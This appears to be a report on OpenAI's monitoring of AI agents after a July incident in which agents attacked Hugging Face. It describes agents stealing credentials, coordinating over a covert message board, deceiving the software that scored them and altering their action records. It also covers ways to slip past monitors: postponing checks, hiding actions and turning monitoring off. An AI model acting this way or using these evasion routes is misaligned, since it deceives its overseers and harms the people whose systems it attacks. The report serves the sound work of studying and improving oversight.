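Here a1 to an are the activations, w1 to wn are weights learned in training, b is a constant, and s is the score. If s is above a threshold, the classifier raises a flag. For example, with three activations of 0.2, 1.5 and -0.4, weights of 0.5, 2 and 1, and a constant of -1, the score is 1.7, so the classifier would raise a flag if the threshold were 1. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the server has already computed them, so the classifier adds little arithmetic. This makes it practical to check every token, which would take far too much computation with a second large model.

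Flagged cases go to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of its activity. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The full sequence matters because a single step, such as listing a directory, may look harmless.

If the concern holds up, the system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding it. A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a highest-priority alert, which pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

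The two limits add up to an hour, and agents can do a lot in that time. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI's agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's systems on July 11, three minutes after an agent had uploaded a file. Working credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. A monitor with these limits can therefore cut short an attack that takes days to develop, but it may not prevent a particular theft.

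OpenAI also has monitors that can intervene sooner. Auto-Review, a feature of its coding agent Codex, has another model check any tool call that needs extra permissions before the call runs. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that Auto-Review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the July incident. OpenAI separately describes a monitor for long-running sessions that follows the agent's whole course of action and can pause the session until the user has reviewed it.

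### The cost and the claimed benefit

OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the agents it monitors, or about 200 hours of processor time for every 1,000 the agents use. The figure varies widely between workloads. Monitoring may take a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing power, because much of the company's work may be outside the system.

That is a lot of computing compared with the kernel monitors, most of which slowed realistic tasks by less than 10%. But a kernel monitor mainly records events, and someone still has to work out what they mean. OpenAI's system uses its extra computing power for that interpretation.

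To limit the cost, an operator can monitor only the riskiest work. For models at least as capable as its Sol models, OpenAI requires the system during all reinforcement learning and all tests that involve tools. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well.) On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its stronger Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools.

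OpenAI says that if the new system had been running in July, it would have detected the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The main message board opened late on July 8 and the first disclosure of data came early on July 11, so the page would have come within about 30 hours of the board's opening. This would have been much earlier than the July 19 alert that led to the actual response.

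This estimate is for a system that OpenAI built after it knew what the agents had done, and OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight had improved its reviews' ability to find this type of behaviour. It has not published the test behind the estimate or the number of false alarms that the same settings would have produced. A page also helps only if people act on it, and responders did not do so on June 27, so the new rule about pausing may matter as much as the classifiers.

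### What the coverage figures count

A monitor at the model server can miss whole categories of traffic if the operator has not connected them to it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the exceptions were mainly custom or local set-ups. The system then reviewed each session after it ended. Over five months, it had reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it.

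Rein and Kaufman (2026) later made a much lower estimate, that 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, as CNA reported in October. Their paper, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describes three weeks that one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent inside OpenAI, with access to its code and staff.

The two estimates do not contradict each other as much as they seem to, because they count different things.

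| Estimate | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| More than 99.9% covered (OpenAI, March 2026) | Traffic from internal coding agents | Other kinds of agent |
| 99.2% eligible (METR and Redwood Research, October 2026) | Traffic from internal Codex agents | Eligible traffic that the monitor missed |
| 75% to 94% eligible (METR and Redwood Research, October 2026) | Agent traffic through OpenAI's main programming interface, from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | The same, and a separate service that researchers use to run models |

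The 99.9% and 99.2% figures are the most comparable because both concern coding agents. The wider range comes mostly from including other agents. The researchers could not measure how much traffic went through the separate research service, so the share for the whole company could be higher or lower.

Not all "eligible" traffic was monitored. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) explains that the term covers traffic OpenAI intended to send to a monitor, some of which could be lost to errors, overload or bugs. Outright errors affected less than 0.2% of requests. More traffic was lost when an agent condensed its history to free up space, because the monitor skipped those steps. The researchers estimated that on the order of 10% of eligible Codex traffic went unmonitored this way from May to July. If that is right, the monitor processed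 about nine-tenths of Codex traffic in those months, not 99.2%. OpenAI's staff had already found the problem, and they fixed it during the visit.

*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports another gap. The monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent could postpone the check indefinitely by continuing to work. Classifiers that run at every token don't have this weakness. The researchers also found a way for agents to hide hundreds of recent actions from the monitor, and settings that turned monitoring off for new agents. They could not determine whether any agent had used these gaps. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not checked the fixes.

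All of these estimates are now out of date because the review covered the system as it stood on and before July 21, while OpenAI was expanding it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They still help explain the July incident. OpenAI's earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal coding agents, and it did not cover reinforcement learning runs at all when the review began. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a security test, so near-complete coverage of coding agents did little to catch them.

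### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

The automated investigators depend partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts or answers. This text revealed a lot in the July incident. OpenAI found that its models were "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the software that scored them. METR found that agents tried hard to alter the record of their actions but not their reasoning, even though anyone with the full transcript could read it. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged at all.

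METR was not sure why the agents behaved this way, but suggested that they may have learned not to worry about their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. In OpenAI's earlier paper, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. Most of the cheating continued, but the model learned to hide its intent, so a monitor that relied on the reasoning would have found less to flag. OpenAI recommended against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning.

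Operators should keep the monitor's output out of training. If training penalises reasoning that the monitor flags, the model may learn to write reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag. An operator who wants to train away bad behaviour can penalise the behaviour itself, or fix the task that rewarded it, without penalising the reasoning. Classifiers that read activations don't depend on what the model writes, but training against their scores could probably weaken them in the same way.

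OpenAI's result concerns cheating on tasks. Messages between agents should be somewhat harder to hide, because a message normally has to appear in one agent's output and another's input, even if the sender leaves its purpose out of its reasoning. A monitor for communication should therefore compare agents' outputs with other agents' inputs and treat the reasoning as additional evidence.

### Why one transcript at a time is not enough

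OpenAI describes its investigators as following the activity of an individual agent. But coordination involves more than one agent, and each agent's part in it can look innocent. For example, one agent might create an oddly named directory and another might list the contents of a cache, and neither event alone would justify an urgent alert.

Comparing every agent with every other quickly becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. There are n(n - 1)/2 pairs among n agents, so the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's main board form 719,400 pairs. If each transcript has two million tokens, reading all of them once takes 2.4 billion tokens, or six minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest rate that OpenAI gave METR's investigators. Reading both transcripts for every pair takes 2.88 trillion tokens, or five days at the same rate. Comparing pairs could still miss a plan that made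 sense only when someone read the work of ten agents together.

A cheaper method is to search for text that moves from one agent to another. The model server can do this as follows:

1. It splits each agent's output into short overlapping runs of words and stores a fingerprint of each run, with the agent's identity and the time.
2. When new text enters another agent's input, it calculates the same fingerprints and looks them up.
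3. If a fingerprint matches an earlier output from a different agent, it records a possible message from that agent to this one.
4. It discards runs that many agents receive from a common source, such as task instructions, manuals and error messages.

If each fingerprint covers five consecutive words, "the test file is missing, send it" gives three fingerprints, the first being "the test file is missing". If B's input contains the note, all three match. The work depends on how much text the agents produce, not on the number of pairs of agents. The method can also match encoded text without decoding it, as long as the receiver gets exactly the characters that the sender's model wrote. It should work well on the messages on OpenAI's board, which were long, unusual directory names.

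It works poorly on short, ordinary phrases, since many agents might write "the test file is missing" independently. It also fails if an agent rephrases what it read before passing it on, or if a script rather than the model produces the message. The operator can cover some of these cases with the logs of shared services, which record who wrote and read each entry regardless of wording.

Public accounts of current work mostly describe reviews after the event rather than live monitoring of coordination. OpenAI used AI models to search the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs, which is how it found agents improvising channels during training. METR matched messages on the board with the agents that wrote and read them. Neither of OpenAI's published lists of what its monitors look for includes messages between agents, although the escalation rules it is developing do include unauthorised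 coordination. OpenAI also plans to train its agents to resist messages over unverified channels, which could limit the harm from messages that monitors miss. For example, an agent that ignored the notes in May would not have helped to turn them into a board.

### When almost every alert is false

Even an accurate monitor is hard to use because unauthorised messages are usually rare. Suppose agents exchange a million messages, 100 of them unauthorised, and the monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

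| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Authorised | About 5,000 | About 994,900 | 999,900 |

Of roughly 5,095 alerts, only 95 are real, or about one in 54. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes about 850 hours. Staff who find nothing wrong 50 times in a row are also likely to check the next alert less carefully.

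It therefore makes sense to use several stages. Suppose an automated investigator rechecks the alerts, keeping 90% of the real ones and only 1% of the false ones. About 86 real alerts and 50 false ones remain, which a person can check in 23 hours, but the system now misses about 14 unauthorised messages instead of five. The calculation assumes that the investigator makes different mistakes from the first stage. If the same clever wording deceives both, the second stage helps less than calculated here.

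Real monitors may do worse than 95%. In March, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitor missed in everyday traffic, as IT Brief UK reported. An operator can count false alarms by checking each alarm, but can count missed messages only if someone finds them by other means.

False alerts make up a smaller share of all alerts as unauthorised messages become more common. If 70,000 of the million messages were unauthorised, about as many as OpenAI's agents sent on their main board, the same monitor would raise 66,500 real alerts and 4,650 false ones, so 93% of its alerts would be correct. Unfortunately, the best time to intervene is at the beginning, when a busy cache contains only one unauthorised message.

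An operator can make real alerts easier to find by grouping alerts by service. Suppose the 5,000 false alarms are spread evenly over 500 services, about ten each. If all 95 real alerts involve one package repository, that repository has about 105 alerts and stands out, even though nobody could have identified the real alerts individually. The operator could also group alerts by task or by time. Grouping does not help with a single message, but few groups of agents can coordinate for long with only one message.

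### What it cost to analyse 1,300 transcripts

METR's investigation suggests how much it could cost to follow up a serious alert. Its AI analysts used $400,000 worth of credits, or around $300 a transcript. That includes repeated experiments, so a routine review should cost less. But reviewing 20,000 of the agents in OpenAI's tests in the same depth would cost about $6 million.

Speed was also a constraint. OpenAI first limited the analysts, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, to 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally to 400 million. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators found these hard to follow and often had to accept conclusions they could not check.

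Some of the analysts' conclusions were wrong. One analyst reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Another did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. When METR asked for a second review, the new analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR concluded that the analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. This is a serious fault in a monitor, because an agent that has persuaded itself to break a rule will have written down its reasons, and the monitor may accept them.

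The results also depended on how the investigators phrased the question. One search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%. A search for agents that had succeeded in altering their records missed the agent that founded the main board.

METR could not rule out that the AI analysts had misled it on purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the model was reporting partly on copies of itself, and reading the transcripts might have encouraged it to side with those copies. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed them. An operator can lower this risk by using a different model for the analysis and by having people read a random sample of the transcripts from beginning to end. The sample would have to be small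 because each transcript is millions of tokens long. METR judged that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes, but that people could not have done a comparable investigation without AI in the time available.
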